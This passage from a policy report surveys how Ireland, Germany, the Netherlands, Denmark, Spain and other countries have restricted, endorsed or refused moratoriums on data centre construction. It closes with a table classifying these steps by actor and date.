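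Under that phrase, a council could reasonably argue that an area with a congested grid is not an appropriate location. But Irish planning law lets ministers overrule a development plan that contradicts national or regional policy. Peter Burke, then the minister responsible for planning, used this power, and later published LEAP as enterprise minister.

The council could then only ask the national government to act. It passed a motion by another People Before Profit councillor, Jess Spear, to write to the climate minister requesting a national moratorium, according to People Before Profit's *South Dublin County Council Passes Motion on Data Centre Moratorium*. Spear argued that Ireland has to choose between housing and data centres because it does not have enough electricity for both.

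In County Kildare, campaigners tried to change the zoning of land instead. The local plan for 2021 to 2027 reserves certain sites exclusively for data centres, including some in Naas, where Microsoft wants to build a campus. *Data centre protesters vow to fight on* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a large crowd protested outside the council building in late September 2026 before councillors rejected motions on the zoning. Residents said they would fight Microsoft's project at "every step" (Dalton, *Naas residents plan to fight data centre plan at 'every step'*, 2026).

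Zoning does not guarantee planning permission, but it makes refusal harder because the council has already decided that the land is suitable for a data centre. The plan expires in 2027, so campaigners may soon have another chance to change it. Rezoning the land might not stop Microsoft if the company already has permission by then.

The High Court could affect new projects more than any of these motions. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the law group ClientEarth are challenging the regulator's connection policy. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing The Irish Times, says the case centres on the 20% of new data centres' energy that could come from non-renewable sources. For a site drawing a steady 100 MW, 20% is 175 gigawatt-hours a year, and generating all of it in efficient gas plants would emit about 60,000 tonnes of CO2.

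If the groups win, the regulator may have to write a new policy. Grid companies could hesitate to offer connections in the meantime, which might lead to another pause in Ireland even if no politician votes for one.

### Germany's efficiency law

The German government wants to double the country's data centre capacity by 2030, but Germany has unusually strict efficiency rules. Under the Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, data centres that open from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2. Older ones must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. From 2027, operators must also cover all their electricity use with renewable power, although they can do this by buying certificates.

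New data centres must also reuse some of their waste heat, with an initial target of 10%. The German government could not yet say how much CO2 this saves, because the rule covers only sites opened since 1 July, according to an October press notice from the Bundestag, *Nutzung von Abwärme aus Rechenzentren* (2026). For a data centre that uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, 10% could heat almost 6,000 typical German homes if the heat arrived when people needed it.

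On 24 June 2026, one week before the rules for new data centres took effect, the cabinet adopted a bill to loosen the act. The bill would give operators more time to meet efficiency requirements and switch to renewable energy. Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026) reports that the government promised relief for companies while the opposition called the bill a step backwards.

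A delay can increase electricity use considerably. If a site with 100 MW of servers ran at a PUE of 1.5 instead of 1.3, it would draw another 20 MW for cooling and other overheads. At full load, that is 175 gigawatt-hours a year, about as much as 58,000 German households use. An operator might respond that rebuilding an old data centre's cooling system is expensive and that customers would have to move out during the work.

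The government says it wants to simplify the law and bring it back into line with EU requirements. *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* (Oder, 2026) reports that environmental groups and the industry disagreed sharply before a parliamentary committee hearing in October. The industry association Bitkom (2026) asked for further changes to the bill, including workable requirements and rules harmonised across Europe.

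Common European rules would keep developers from choosing a country because its standards are low. But the EU has no minimum efficiency standards for data centres yet, and the Commission does not plan to propose them until 2027. Until those standards apply, reducing German rules to the EU level would leave operators with reporting duties but few limits on what they consume.

Burtscher argued against the bill in October in a guest article for netzpolitik.org, *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (2026). Burtscher says the government should limit data centres' energy use and make use of their waste heat, and accuses it of giving in to large technology companies. That same week, the government and the chip company Nvidia had announced closer cooperation. The cabinet had adopted the bill four months earlier, so the timing does not show that Nvidia influenced it.

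### The petition and the vote in the Bundestag

Over the summer of 2026, the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch collected more than 160,000 signatures on a petition against the proposed changes. Turki reports that members of parliament from the Greens, the Left Party and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to accept the petition, but the conservative CDU/CSU refused. Accepting a petition means receiving it from the campaigners, and does not commit a party to vote for its demands.

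The SPD's decision is the most interesting because the party governs with the CDU/CSU. Its ministers sit in the cabinet that adopted the bill, and the CDU/CSU lacks the seats to pass it alone. Julian Bothe of AlgorithmWatch said the CDU/CSU wanted to weaken the rules even more than the government's draft would. AlgorithmWatch and the Munich Environmental Institute therefore directed their next campaign at both governing parties. By early November, more than 20,000 people had emailed the two parties' members on the parliament's energy committee.

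The Greens went further in a motion of 24 September, which calls for grid companies to give preference to particularly efficient and sustainable data centres when allocating connections, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026). This would improve on Frankfurt's pro rata system without stopping other projects entirely, although the least efficient applicants might never get a connection if the grid is full.

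Neither the petition nor the Greens' motion, as the parliament's press service summarises it, calls for a moratorium. The 160,000 signatures are therefore not evidence of German support for the coalition's demand, although many signatories may well favour a pause. Both the petition and the motion predate the protests on 6 November.

*Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026) mentions that the Bundestag first debated the bill on the night before 25 September. The Bundestag expected to vote on it in November, but it is unclear whether it did. If the bill passes, Germany will loosen its limits on data centres while campaigners are asking Europe to tighten them. If it fails, developers can still build as long as they comply with the existing law.

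### The Netherlands, Denmark and other countries

The Dutch government has already done part of what the coalition asks by restricting hyperscale data centres and giving housing priority on the grid. But it did not support stopping the Microsoft project in Amsterdam when Ines Kostić and Christine Teunissen of the Party for the Animals asked about the site in 2026. The two MPs' questions show that they were concerned about the project, but not that they support a moratorium.

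Denmark also uses the grid to set priorities, with emergency rules that put data centres at the back of the queue for connections. How much this slows construction depends on how much power the customers ahead of them want. If the grid has 100 MW to spare and other customers want 60 MW, a data centre can still get 40 MW. If the others want 100 MW or more, the rule works like a moratorium until the operator expands the grid. Unlike a planning freeze, it does not stop a developer that already has a connection.

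Spain has chosen to regulate data centres by royal decree, which ministers can adopt without a vote in parliament. In 2025 the government consulted on a draft covering reporting, energy efficiency and waste heat. The rules would help residents find out how much water and power a site uses, a central complaint of Spanish campaigners, but they would not pause construction.

The French government has announced 63 data centres and plans faster procedures for them, while politicians on the left have called for a pause.

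Reuters reported on 29 October 2026, a week before the protests, that Google's site in Finland was under criminal investigation. Such an investigation may lead to penalties if a company broke the law, but it does not settle how many data centres Finland should have, and other developers can keep building while it continues.

### Who adopted, endorsed or refused a moratorium

The table sorts the main steps with known dates, including those from the United Kingdom, into four classes. Only People Before Profit's bill came after 6 November 2026.

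| Class | Who | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | Pause of about a year on new data centres | July 2019 |
| Adopted | Dutch government | Nine-month pause on hyperscale sites | February 2022 |
| Adopted | South Dublin County Council | Ban on new data centres, overturned by a minister | 2022 |
| Endorsed | Social Democrats (Ireland) | Dáil motion to pause building | September 2021 |
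| Endorsed | Sinn Féin | Call for a moratorium until a risk analysis | Between 2020 and 2025 |
| Endorsed | Labour (Ireland) | Dáil motion for a moratorium and a levy | 17 June 2026 |
| Endorsed | SNP National Council | Support for a temporary moratorium | Early July 2026 |
| Endorsed | Green Party of England and Wales | Call for a pause, with small sites exempt | 28 August 2026 |
| Endorsed | Scottish Parliament | Non-binding vote for no decisions before new guidance | 16 September 2026 |
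| Endorsed | People Before Profit | Announcement of a bill against new planning permissions | 16 November 2026 |
| Restricted by other means | Dutch government | Priority for housing on the grid | April 2024 |
| Restricted by other means | Irish energy regulator | Conditions for new grid connections | December 2025 |
| Restricted by other means | Germany | Efficiency and waste heat rules for new sites, which the government wants to loosen | In force from July 2026 |
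| Restricted by other means | Scottish Government | Compulsory environmental assessment above 50 MW | September 2026 |
| Refused | Irish government | Rejection of Labour's motion | 17 June 2026 |
| Refused | British government | Rejection of the Greens' proposal | 28 August 2026 |

Some of these cases could be classified differently. Ireland's connection conditions are restrictions, but developers experienced them as a loosening because they replaced a stricter halt. The Scottish vote counts as an endorsement because it does not bind councils, although it has delayed at least one decision. Germany's government is not listed among those that refused a moratorium because the documented dispute there is about efficiency rules.

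Most parties that endorsed a pause were in opposition and would not have had to deal with its effects on investment. The SNP is the exception, and its ministers avoided a formal moratorium even after their party and the Scottish Parliament had backed one. The Dutch government did impose a short, narrow pause.
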